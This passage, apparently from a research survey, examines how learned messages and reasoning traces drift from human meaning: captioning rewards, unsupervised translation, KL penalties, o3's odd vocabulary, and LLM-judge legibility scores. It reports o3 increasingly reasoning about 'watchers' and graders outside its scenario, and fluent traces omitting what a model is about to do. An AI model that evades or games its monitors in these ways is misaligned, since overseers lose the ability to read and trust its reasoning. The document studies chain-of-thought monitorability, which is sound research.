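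In an unusual scene, the false caption could earn a higher reward. Suppose the photograph shows a cat chasing a dog, and human captions again describe the opposite 80% of the time. If swaps produced a fifth of the negative examples, the ideal grammar head would score the true caption 0.91 and the false one 0.98. The false caption would gain 0.07 from the grammar head and lose 0.01 from CLIP-S. A captioner trained this way might drift toward describing what usually happens.

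This drift is predicted from how the reward works, and neither Cho and colleagues nor Moratelli and colleagues counted swapped roles in their captioners' output. The captioners were trained on human captions before reinforcement learning, which may have kept most roles correct. The evidence about CLIP comes from captions that researchers wrote or altered, so it shows that the reward can miss swapped roles but not how often a trained captioner swaps them.

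Captions can also stay close to human text without a grammar classifier. Dessì and colleagues had a frozen CLIP model use a caption to pick one photograph out of 100, and they rewarded the captioner according to how much better the caption fitted the target than the other photographs. On MS COCO, which Cho and colleagues also used, this training lowered BLEU only from 32.60 to 32.31, whereas Cho and colleagues' training with CLIP-S alone lowered it from 32.5 to 6.2. The form of the reward may explain part of the difference, but Dessì and colleagues also used a very low learning rate, which would have kept the captioner close to its original English.

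People found photographs more easily with some of these captions, but that doesn't show the captions were accurate. One called a cartoon avatar a bird but still helped a person pick the right picture because it mentioned a pink nose. A caption that swapped the dog and the cat would also work if no other photograph contained both animals.

All three captioning experiments used a frozen scorer, so they don't directly test a discriminator's effect on messages between agents that learn together. None of them tested meaning directly either, for example by showing people one photograph of a dog chasing a cat and another of a cat chasing a dog, and asking which one a trained speaker had described.

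## Translating an invented protocol into English from unpaired text

In the two-object game, each message is a single word, so the language model can score only that word. In real sentences, "blue" often comes before "sky" and "red" before "wine", so a speaker that swapped the two colors would sometimes write phrases that a language model scores as improbable. This is the best reason to think that a reward for natural text could keep words tied to their meanings.

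*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 assigns "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". With a log-likelihood reward weighted at 0.1, a speaker's reward would be at least 0.69 lower for the second sentence than for the first.

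Longer messages give a wrong word more chances to conflict with the rest of the text. In another example, an imaginary whale has just come back from a reef with many sea turtles. A mistranslation that puts the whale in an ocean basin is at first as probable as the correct version, but becomes about 10,000 times less probable once the text mentions the reef. Even if the translation uses "basin" throughout, it is still about 1,000 times less probable than the correct version, presumably because turtles don't live in deep ocean basins.

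Statistics of this kind can break a simple code completely. In *Learning the joint distribution of two sequences*, Mariooryad, Kao and colleagues (2022) replaced each letter of some English text, and the space, with a different character. They compared how often pairs of characters occurred in the coded text and in other, uncoded English. About 80% of training runs recovered the whole code. The other runs fitted the coded text visibly badly, so they had got stuck in the search rather than found a second, equally natural reading.

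### How translation without paired text works

Unsupervised machine translation applies the same idea to whole languages. It trains on two collections of text, one in each language, with no sentence matched to its translation.

Typically, a network first learns to predict English text and then continues training on the other language. The two languages end up sharing a set of vectors, in which words used in similar ways should be close together. Some systems align the vectors by adjusting them until a discriminator can't distinguish the two languages.

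Two more kinds of training turn this network into a translator. In denoising, it receives a sentence with some words missing or out of order and learns to restore the original, which teaches it to write naturally in each language. In back-translation, it translates a sentence into the other language and back, and learns to recover the original.

Recovering the original message from its translation doesn't guarantee that the translation is correct. Suppose an invented protocol uses s1 for red and s2 for blue. A correct translator turns s1 into "red" and back into s1, while a translator with the colors swapped turns s1 into "blue" and back into s1. Both recover every message, so only the naturalness of the English can distinguish them.

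To see how much naturalness helps, suppose 40% of English captions mention a red bus, 40% a blue sky, 10% a blue bus and 10% a red sky. The agents' messages describe the same things in the same proportions.

| Translator | Original messages recovered | Average log-probability of the English |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | all | −1.19 |
| Colors swapped | all | −2.03 |
| Colors and nouns both swapped | all | −1.19 |

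Swapping only the colors produces mostly improbable phrases, blue buses and red skies. If the translator also swaps "bus" and "sky", red buses and blue skies trade places, and the English is exactly as natural as the correct translation, provided the two are equally common. If their shares were 45% and 35%, the double swap would lower the average log-probability by 0.025, compared with 0.84 for swapping the colors alone. Rewarding natural English can therefore discourage swaps between words that appear in different contexts, but the penalty can still be small if the translator swaps the surrounding words too.

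### Messages from picture games

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) used this method on codes that agents had invented in picture games. The speaker described a photograph with six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and the listener had to pick it out of ten. The agents received no English. The researchers then trained a translator on the recorded messages and on human captions from the same collection of photographs, without matching any message to a caption. The conditions were favorable because the messages and captions were about the same kinds of scene.

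In the game's four versions, the nine other photographs were random, came from nine different categories, shared the target's broad category (a cow when the target is a giraffe), or shared its exact category (another giraffe). The table also includes untrained agents, whose messages are close to noise. BLEU is the best match with any of five human captions, and the CLIP score measures how well the English fits the photograph.

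| Other photographs | Listener's success | Symbols used | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.2% | 68% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Different categories | 78.4% | 66% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Same broad category | 77.4% | 73% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Same exact category | 70.5% | 56% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 100% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

The BLEU scores are low but far above those for untrained agents, so the translator was clearly using information in the messages. The CLIP scores are less encouraging. Human captions score 0.29, and even the best translations covered only 29% of the distance from noise to that score. The lead over noise is between one and two standard errors of about 0.02 each. The correlation between the two kinds of score was 0.26, so translations that resembled a human caption were only slightly more likely to fit the photograph.

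Levy and colleagues describe the translations as coherent. They define perplexity as one of their measures but report no values for it, so the evidence for fluency is the examples they print.

The researchers had expected harder games to produce more detailed, more translatable messages, but the results didn't fit that pattern. Agents that had to tell apart photographs from the same broad category sent the most varied messages, and the translations of these had the lowest BLEU score. When all the photographs showed the same kind of thing, the agents used fewer symbols and the translations scored somewhat higher. The researchers suspect that these agents relied on features such as camera angle, background and object size. Captions rarely mention camera angles, so if the researchers are right, a caption-like translation could score reasonably well while leaving out what the message was meant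 to convey.

Many of the printed translations are fluent but name the wrong thing. A dog on a bed with a stuffed animal became a child, a truck became a bus, a red and white bus became a blue and white one, and a woman on a tennis court became a man. These examples don't show how common such errors were overall, because Levy and colleagues chose them from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores.

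They also don't show that the translator had swapped any meanings. The agents may never have encoded the bus's color, in which case "blue" was a guess that made the caption sound complete. A separate test on simpler photographs used the message to predict which of 12 categories the main object belonged to. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.643, so even the kind of object was often unclear.

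A test on Chinese captions avoids this problem because people can read the source. The translator turned a caption about two zebras strolling on grassland into "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field," which is natural English but names the wrong animals. The overall BLEU score for Chinese was 5.65, lower than for any of the invented protocols, but the system had fewer Chinese captions to learn from.

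For future work, Levy and colleagues suggest translating messages into English and back, then checking whether the original listener still understands them. This would reveal lost detail but miss consistently swapped meanings, because the second translation would undo the swap. Asking a person to find the photograph from the English alone would reveal both problems.

### Words with similar neighbors

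Research on human languages suggests that numbers, months and names are most at risk of being mistranslated. In *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017), an early system translated the French "octobre" as "May" and replaced a number with another close to it. *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2019) reports that an older system turned 34 into 32 and the Sunday Telegraph into The Times of London. The paper's own system avoided these errors on the same sentences, so better methods help.

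*CUNI Systems for the Unsupervised News Translation Task in WMT 2019* (2019) also reports trouble with names, and calls random mistranslations of them its most severe type of error. Its developers preferred to omit a name or leave it untranslated, because they thought a random name did more harm.

Larger systems still made such mistakes. In *Bilex Rx*, Jones, Caswell and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce them in translation models covering about 200 languages, many without paired text. They cite earlier models, from *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022), that translated "lion" as "hyena", "snake", "rabbit" or "seizures", depending on the language. Those models were remarkably fluent, and their good automatic scores hid the errors. In Jones and colleagues' own examples, an Oromo sentence about pie became one about sandwiches, and a Bambara speaker's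 wish to be a dog for a day became a wish to be a crocodile.

Jones and colleagues attribute the errors to the similar contexts in which the words appear. Animal names occur in similar sentences, so a model without paired text needs a great deal of context to tell them apart. October and May are an even clearer case, because almost any sentence about one month would also make sense about the other. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* suggests that spelling could help match the French "octobre" with "October", but an arbitrary symbol such as s17 doesn't resemble any English word.

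Adding a small amount of paired data can help where a large amount of unpaired text isn't enough. Jones and colleagues found that word lists improved translation, and that a carefully checked list of about 4,000 short entries per language helped more than much larger, noisier ones. When Mariooryad and colleagues tried to match spelling to pronunciation, training failed with two minutes of paired speech or less. With five minutes, added to many hours of unpaired material, the error rate for predicted speech sounds was 9.4%. The same five minutes alone gave 49.6%, so the unpaired material helped, but it needed some pairs to start from.

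### When unpaired text is enough

Goldwasser and colleagues worked out conditions under which text alone can identify a translation. Their motivation was whale communication, for which nobody has any paired text. They assume that a correct translator f exists within a known family of possible translators, and that a language model ρ can judge how plausible an English sentence is. Given source messages x₁ to x_m, the method picks the translator that minimizes

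Σ log [1 / ρ(f(xᵢ))]

This is the same as maximizing a likelihood reward, with the translator in place of the speaker, so the theory also bears on when such a reward could pick out the right meanings.

In one model, each sentence states which animal eats which. The English text says that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans). The Welsh text has three similar sentences with the words "siarc", "eog" and "bennog". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, so it must mean "shark". Sharks eat "eog" in another sentence, so it means "salmon", and "bennog" means "herring".

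Without the sentence about sharks eating sharks, the only facts in the Welsh text would be that siarc eat eog and eog eat bennog. The three words could then mean shark, salmon and herring, or salmon, herring and mysidacea. Every translated sentence would be true under either reading, and repeating the same Welsh sentences a million times wouldn't show which was right.

For random languages of this kind, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most a constant times

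log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

Here n is the number of English words, r the number of source words, m the number of source sentences, d the average number of facts about each thing, and α the agreement between the facts in the two languages. Increasing m reduces only the second term. The first term shrinks as d or α increases, so a language that expresses more facts about each thing is easier to translate.

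The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that each source word always has the same translation and that different words have different translations. A second model assumes no such structure, but requires the translator to have a short description compared with the language. Co-trained agents needn't satisfy either condition. For example, the private meaning of "Mike has a hat" seemed to depend on the pair of pictures, and a word-for-word dictionary couldn't recover such a meaning.

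Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only errors that sound implausible. Goldwasser and colleagues define "plausible ambiguities" as alternative translations that the language model would rarely rule out, such as one that swaps "left" and "right". They note that some of these ambiguities require supervision, meaning examples of correct translations, to resolve. They also suggest that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

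The same limit applies to a newer proposal for checking whale translators. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) suggests testing whether the translated segments make more sense in their original order than when shuffled. A translator that produced unrelated sentences should fail this test, but one that consistently swapped left and right could pass.

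### Whether form can determine meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, however much text it is given. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it. That intention concerns something outside language. A system trained only on form never receives speakers' intentions, so it can't learn how expressions relate to them.

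Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. But when the other asks for help making a weapon from sticks to fend off a bear, the octopus can't give any, because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are. In a second example, they consider a model trained on English text and on photographs, with nothing linking the two. They argue that it couldn't answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

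This seems to contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose translator's error falls as the language becomes richer. Much of the conflict disappears because the two systems have different tasks. Goldwasser and colleagues' translator only has to match one set of sentences to another, and an English reader then connects the words to sharks and salmon. Bender and Koller's octopus has to act on the message itself, without such a reader. Bender and Koller accept that unsupervised translation would seem to challenge their conclusion if it were as good as supervised translation, but they suggest it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

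Researchers disagree about how much form can reveal about an unfamiliar language. Bender and Koller think the quantity of text doesn't matter, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues show that the right kind of text can rule out nearly all wrong translations. But their proof assumes that both languages describe overlapping facts and that the correct translation is plausible English, which is already information about what the messages mean. These assumptions are reasonable for French and probably for much of what whales communicate, but less so for agents that may be signaling brightness or camera angle.

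### Which meanings text can fix

Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, tested what structure can determine by trying to match two sets of judgments about how similar colors are, without knowing which color was which. If the colors are evenly spaced hues around a circle, every rotation fits equally well, and adding more hues doesn't help. With 93 colors of varied hue, saturation and brightness, a thorough search put colors close to where they belonged but always swapped at least one pair of near-identical colors.

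Words behave similarly, judging by the translation errors. Text statistics can usually establish that a message is about an animal, a month or a tennis court, because these subjects have quite different vocabularies. They can also identify a more specific meaning when enough facts set it apart, as nursing distinguishes mothers from fathers. Two meanings remain interchangeable when the surrounding text would be about equally natural with either, as is often true of months, nearby numbers, personal names, left and right, and similar animals. Colors are in between, since skies and fire engines have typical colors but jackets and buses can be almost any color.

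Even when text statistics identify the right meaning, a likelihood reward may not enforce it. Suppose a speaker swaps "mother" and "father", which makes one sentence in a hundred 1,000 times less probable and leaves the rest unaffected. Over 10,000 sentences, the correct reading is 10^300 times as probable as the swapped one, so a codebreaker would have no doubt. But with a weight of 0.1 on the likelihood reward, the swap lowers the speaker's reward by an average of only 0.007 per message. The speaker could avoid even that loss by using "mother" correctly in sentences about nursing and keeping the swap everywhere else. Goldwasser and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each word has one fixed translation, but a likelihood reward doesn't require a speaker to be so consistent.

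## Reasoning traces and messages of language models trained by reinforcement

A language model that reasons before it answers writes a trace, a series of steps in words, and then bases its answer on that trace. The same network writes and reads the trace, so training changes how it does both, as it does when a speaker and listener are trained together. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a phrase in the trace could take on a private meaning, as a caption did in Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game. But today's models are far better at English than those small networks were, so the early results may not carry over.

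### Drift as distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller define drift mathematically. For a prompt x, let P(z, y|x) be the probability that a person would write trace z and answer y, and let π(z, y|x) be the model's probability of writing them. Drift is the average over prompts of

Σ P(z, y|x) log [P(z, y|x) / π(z, y|x)]

where the sum covers every possible trace and answer. This is the KL divergence of the model from human language. Nobody can compute P, so the theorems treat it as unknown but fixed.

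The sum weights each text by how often people write it, so drift is large when the model rarely writes what people commonly write. A model that writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of only log 2 (0.69 nats), while a model that always writes the same ordinary English sentence has infinite drift. The definition therefore covers much more than changes in meaning, and it can assign low drift to a model that often produces unreadable text.

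### Three theorems

In their first theorem, Sullivan and Koller prove that a reward for correct answers alone permits unlimited drift. Their proof uses a model that always writes the trace people are least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be correct. They blend this model with the starting model and gradually reduce the starting model's share. The expected reward never falls below its initial value, but the probability of every other trace approaches zero, so drift grows without limit. If the starting model wrote exactly as people do, drift would be about 4.6 nats when its share had fallen to 1%, and 9.2 nats at 0.01%.

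The proof would also work if the imagined model always wrote the same ordinary trace. Drift becomes infinite because the model stops writing all other traces, whether or not the remaining one is strange.

The second theorem concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict complete examples, each consisting of a problem, a trace and an answer. Sullivan and Koller assume that the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the examples, never rises during this training. Cross-entropy equals a fixed amount plus the KL divergence of the model from the examples, so the model never gets further from the examples than it was at the start. The examples are a fixed distance from human language, so drift has a finite limit.

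That limit may be enormous, because it depends on the largest ratio between how likely people are to write a text and how likely the text is in the training data. If each token of some 256-token trace is twice as likely in human writing as in the training data, the ratio for that trace is 2^256, or about 10^77. The theorem doesn't guarantee that supervised training keeps traces readable, and Sullivan and Koller note that a supervised run can drift further than a reinforcement run on the same task.

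According to the third theorem, any cap on drift also lowers the highest reward a model can reach. A perfect model never gives a wrong answer. People sometimes do, so the perfect model gives zero probability to some things people write, and its drift is infinite. Blending a little of the perfect model into the best model under the cap increases the reward. No model under the cap can earn more than the best one, so the blend's drift must exceed the cap.

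Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance on the hardest tasks. The theorem doesn't support so strong a claim. Suppose people solve a problem 90% of the time, and a model solves it 99.9% of the time while writing correct and incorrect solutions exactly as people write them. Its drift is

0.9 log (0.9/0.999) + 0.1 log (0.1/0.001) = 0.37 nats

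At 99.9999% accuracy, drift is still only 1.06 nats, so a cap at that level would lose at most one correct answer in a million. All of this drift comes from the model writing the good solutions more often, without changing their wording.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers, and that they haven't established how much a realistic cap would reduce reward. They also consider problems that people usually get wrong. If a model's traces stayed the same while its answers became correct, they argue, its faulty reasoning would be followed by right answers and would no longer mean what it used to. But the model could instead learn to write like the few people who solve the problem. Even when nobody has solved it, new reasoning can use words in their ordinary senses, as most new mathematical proofs do.

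### Arithmetic problems and three small models

The experiments test the more modest idea that drift appears when a model has to learn something new. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems. They trained each with reinforcement learning and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, and repeated every run with five random seeds. Their reinforcement learning method, DAPO, compares many attempts at the same problem. They list no KL penalty among its settings.

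To measure how easy the traces were to follow, the researchers cut each one off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other language models then guessed the answer from the partial trace, without seeing the problem. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

The last three columns show the area between the scores for reinforcement learning and supervised training across the cut-off points. A negative number means the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow.

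| Model | Accuracy, reinforcement | Accuracy, supervised | Gap for other models | Gap at similar accuracy | Gap for models trained the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 0.23 | 0.32 | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Gemma, 1B | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

Sullivan and Koller attribute the exception to Qwen's abilities before training. It could already solve many of the problems, but it didn't stop after answering and went on to generate new ones. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few problems at first, so they had to learn new behavior. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models that also differ in design, earlier training and final accuracy.

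The test also does not isolate changes in meaning. The supervised models had learned from a standard set of solutions, whose style the readers may have found familiar. A clear trace also scores poorly at the early cut-offs if it leaves the key calculation until late. If a trace contains an arithmetic mistake, a reader that calculates correctly will disagree with it. Comparing models of similar accuracy reduces this last problem, and the gap remained in that comparison.

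In the last column, the readers were models from the other four runs of the same kind. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement followed each other's traces less well than their supervised counterparts did. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run had drifted in its own direction, much as separately trained pairs settled on different levers in Hu and colleagues' game. If so, a second model trained on the same problems may be a poor monitor of the first model's traces.

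The models did use what they had written. When the researchers replaced a trace with one of similar length from another problem, the average probability of the model's original answer fell in every reported run. The drop was usually large, but only 0.05 for one supervised Gemma model.

The printed traces show more clearly how the wording changed. In the dog-grooming problem, grooming costs $100 and a new customer gets 30% off. The Llama model trained by reinforcement wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", took off $30 and called the remaining $70 the cost of the dog after the discount. It then correctly gave $70 as the cost of the grooming. All the sentences are grammatical and the arithmetic is right, so a likelihood reward based on the text alone would have penalized the trace little.

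In another problem, the same kind of model described 240 as the number of sheep in three cities when it had counted only two cities, then added the third and got the right total. A Gemma model that was told Lily had made 50 friends wrote that she had 100, but still reached the correct combined total of 120.

These could be plain mistakes. One of the supervised Gemma models wrote that 15 minus 15 is 5, which is clearly an arithmetic error and not a private meaning for "minus". To show that "the cost of the dog" had come to mean the cost of grooming, the researchers would have to find the model using such phrases the same way across many problems. They present the traces only as anecdotes. They also note that drift is milder in these small models than in some traces from the largest ones, and that they ran no experiment on the third theorem.

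### What a token-level KL penalty can detect

Developers could add a KL penalty to keep a trace close to the base model's language. In practice, they calculate the penalty one token at a time. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamTR*, a method for training teams of language models, show why this works: the divergence for a whole message is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, given the text before it. For a trace y of T tokens, the penalty in Ziegler and colleagues' formula becomes

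β Σ log [π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) / ρ(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})]

where the sum runs over the tokens t = 1 to T. The reference model ρ receives the problem x, so it is a conditional reference model and can penalize some false statements. But it also receives everything the trained model has written so far, including any odd usage.

Language models tend to give a higher probability to phrases that have already appeared in a text. Suppose the trained model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 after "the cost of the" in the grooming problem. The reference model might give it 0.02 the first time, 0.6 the second and 0.8 the third. The three uses would then add 3.81, 0.41 and 0.12 to the sum. With β at 0.1, the total penalty would be 0.43. If the reference model had given "dog" 0.02 every time, the penalty would have been 1.14, more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

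The penalty for a private usage may therefore fall once the text has established it, though the first use in each new trace still incurs the full penalty. The numbers here are invented, and the argument is based on how the penalty works, not on an experiment.

Xie and colleagues use each agent's previous version as the reference model and limit how far the agent moves from it. This keeps training stable but doesn't tie the agent to human text. Suppose a word's probability doubles in each of ten updates, from 0.0005 to 0.512. The word's log-ratio is only 0.69 between each version and the one before it, but 6.93 between the final version and the original model.

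*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* reported that some recent work on reasoning models drops the penalty, but a 2026 system for messages between small models, described below, keeps one against the frozen base model. Sullivan and Koller's settings list no penalty, so the results for Llama and Gemma show what can happen without a listed penalty, but not how well one would have worked.

### Rewards for staying in one language

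Some developers instead reward a more visible feature of the text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, says that the model's traces sometimes mixed languages. The developers added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the trace that are in the target language. If the target is English, a trace with 95 English words and 5 Chinese words would score 0.95.

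The developers tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, the traces mixed languages steadily more as training went on. The reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. The developers accepted this loss because people found the output more readable.

*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) studied a more extreme case, with models trained on Korean arithmetic problems. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, only 0.3% of the words in the traces were Korean. The researchers classified words by their script and tried a reward of the form

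R = correctness + λ × share of target-language words

This measure and two related ones raised the Korean share to between 82% and 88%. One of the related measures was a fixed bonus for responses written mostly in Korean, but only if they were long enough, because otherwise a model could collect the bonus with a very short text.

Rewarding language consistency can reduce accuracy. *Think Natively* (2025) trained a model to reason in several languages. Removing the language-consistency reward raised accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English.

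Sullivan and Koller see DeepSeek's loss in coding as consistent with their third theorem. A simpler explanation is that a model reasons best in the language it knows best. They also doubt that mixing languages is drift, since bilingual people do it all the time. A Chinese word in an English trace can have its usual meaning.

A language-consistency reward gives the full score to a trace that calls the grooming fee "the cost of the dog", because every word is English. The score would be the same if the model swapped "dog" and "grooming" throughout. This reward is an even cruder check on meaning than a likelihood reward, which at least depends on which English words appear together.

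### The vocabulary of OpenAI's o3

The best-known examples of strange reasoning come from o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. Some of its traces repeat words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" where they make no obvious sense. One contains "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow". Other words in its traces changed less noticeably.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They looked for reasoning about how someone might be grading or monitoring the model outside the scenario it had been given.

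As training progressed, o3 used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and a growing share of these uses referred to graders or monitors outside the scenario. This is the clearest measurement so far of words changing what they refer to during the training of a large language model. It comes from five test scenarios, which the researchers chose partly for technical reasons.

Comparing word frequencies in the traces with those in ordinary web text can pick out "disclaim" and "illusions", because o3 used them far more than people do. "Watchers" and the other words with shifted reference were hard to identify and took extensive reading by hand. A form-based reward, like the frequency comparison, would probably fail to detect these shifts.

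This shift is modest compared with swapping "red" and "blue". "Watchers" is a natural word for people who might be watching, and a reader could often work out who it meant from the surrounding text. The meaning of "Redwood" shifted further. Redwood Research is an AI safety organization. METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed METR's tests to other organizations such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not be a simple mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. In the five scenarios, o3 used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", generally in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment.

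*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites another finding that o3's traces consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage". A person might think "fudge" meant something much milder, although the two meanings are related.

### Whether the strange words do any work

The repeated words are harder to explain. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes, which can act together. One is that the words form a more efficient language for solving problems. If so, removing them should make the model much less accurate.

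These words may instead be a by-product of training. Reinforcement learning usually makes everything in a successful attempt more probable, including parts that didn't help. If a model happens to repeat a word after some good reasoning and then gets the right answer, training strengthens the repetition along with the reasoning. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins several games in red socks and keeps wearing them. If so, removing the words should do little harm.

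The words might also help without meaning anything. A string of filler might move the model away from an unproductive line of thought, much as going for a walk can help a person who is stuck on a problem. In one trace, after repeating "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, the model wrote "Let's step back" and returned to the question in fairly clear English.

Experiments that remove illegible words don't settle what role the words play in a model's reasoning. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose (2025), who found that deleting illegible passages from the traces of several frontier models considerably reduced their performance. This is evidence that the passages were useful, but a model trained to write such passages may also do worse because the edited trace differs from the text it was trained on. The commenter Jozdien raised this difficulty in a reply to 1a3orn and suggested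 that the words weren't part of the reasoning itself but had still become slightly useful to it.

There is also disagreement about which training stage produced the repetition. OpenAI's system card for o3 describes large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning traces, together with a safety method called deliberative alignment. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, this method includes supervised fine-tuning on example traces as well as example answers. A comment on the essay *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* reports that Bronson Schoen, an Apollo researcher who had seen o3's traces from several stages, thought this supervised stage was the most likely cause of the loss of legibility.

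If that is right, reinforcement learning shifted what words like "watchers" referred to in o3, and later supervised training on traces added much of the repetition. This wouldn't contradict Sullivan and Koller's second theorem, which only rules out infinite drift, but it would be a reason not to take the theorem as reassurance about supervised training. The account rests on one researcher's reading of the traces, and OpenAI has not published an experiment comparing training with and without the supervised stage.

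Strange wording doesn't always prevent monitoring. The same comment cites a comparison in which o3 was more monitorable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model known for clean, readable traces. A fluent trace can still leave out what the model is about to do.

### Language models trained to message each other

Reasoning traces involve only one model, so for a closer parallel to the early games, researchers would have to train language models to send messages to each other and then check what the messages mean. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that such training could move both the messages and the models' internal concepts away from human ones. Its evidence that agents can drift after starting with natural language is Lee and colleagues' translation game, so the argument depends on results from very small networks.

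In *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models*, Turkcan (2026) trained models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters. Several agents first solve a problem separately, and a scoring component estimates how likely each solution is to be correct. The agent with the highest score writes a short hint, which agents with low scores use to revise their solutions. The hint's reward is the average over these agents, where each counts as +1 if its answer changes from wrong to right, −1 if it changes from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise.

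Private meanings can develop in this setup because the same trained component writes both the hints and the revisions. Turkcan used a KL penalty to counter this, with a weight of 0.1 and the frozen base model as its reference. Training also lasted only 60 steps, which left little time for drift.

With 32 agents, training the component that writes hints and revisions raised accuracy from 0.680 to 0.705 for the smallest model on GSM8K, and from 0.660 to 0.722 for a 3-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems. Turkcan didn't test whether the hints kept their ordinary meanings, and the higher accuracy doesn't show that they did. The instructions ask for the final answer in each hint, so a listener can improve by copying that number, whatever the rest of the hint means.

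Groups that mixed models of different sizes provide some indirect evidence. These models had trained separately, so they could not have developed a code together. The mixed groups averaged 0.808, compared with 0.717 for a simple majority vote. This resembles the crosstalk test in Kim and colleagues' drawing game. However, the majority vote lacked the scoring component as well as the hints, so the hints may account for only part of the difference.

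Turkcan did check messages against the facts in a separate simulation of traffic signals. Each model controlled an intersection and could warn its neighbors about a blocked road. About 76% of the warnings named a road that was blocked or had recently been, and warnings covered 98% of the time that roads were blocked. But the models had learned these messages by imitating a conventional controller, so the result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would have preserved the messages' meaning.

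*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* tests meaning more directly. Its protocol shows two agents the same events and approves a term only if they apply it in nearly the same way. It repeats the test to detect later drift. Restricting fine-tuned language models to approved terms reduced their disagreements by 51%. But the test compares the agents only with each other. If both used "red" for blue objects and "blue" for red ones, they would agree on every event and both words would pass.

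## Readability scores from LLM judges

Two agents can agree on what their messages mean while a person misunderstands them. Some researchers therefore have an LLM judge grade how easily a person could follow the text. Unlike a perplexity score or a grammar classifier, an LLM judge can follow an argument and can often recognize a false statement. Whether it does so depends on its instructions and on what it receives along with the text.

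### What the prompts ask for

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, presents an LLM judge that gives each reasoning trace two scores from 0 to 4, for legibility and coverage. Legibility measures how well an ordinary reader of the prompt's language can follow the reasoning. Gibberish scores 0, a mixture of clear and senseless passages scores 2, and a trace that is easy to follow throughout scores 4. Coverage measures how many of the steps needed to reach the answer appear in the trace.

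Neither score measures correctness. In one example in the prompt, the model correctly calculates the long side of a right triangle in its trace, then rejects the result because of an invented "Newton's law of triangles" and calculates a wrong one. Its final answer is still correct, and the trace gets 4 on both scales. This makes sense because the researchers wanted to know whether a person could spot bad reasoning in a trace, and a clearly written mistake is easy to spot.

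Three prompts from 2026 also exclude truth from the score. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check that changing a model's style hasn't damaged its writing. *CLORE* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses another to measure how much of a mathematical solution is unreadable or irrelevant. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses the third to grade fluency.

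| Prompt | Scale | What the judge receives | Instruction about truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emmons and colleagues | 0 to 4 | Task, trace and final answer | Don't grade the quality of the reasoning |
| Anand and colleagues | 1 to 5 | User's prompt and two responses | Don't penalize false claims |
| Wu and colleagues | 0 to 100% illegible | Problem and response | Don't judge the final answer |
| *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* | 0 to 4 | A piece of text alone | Ignore factual content and relevance |

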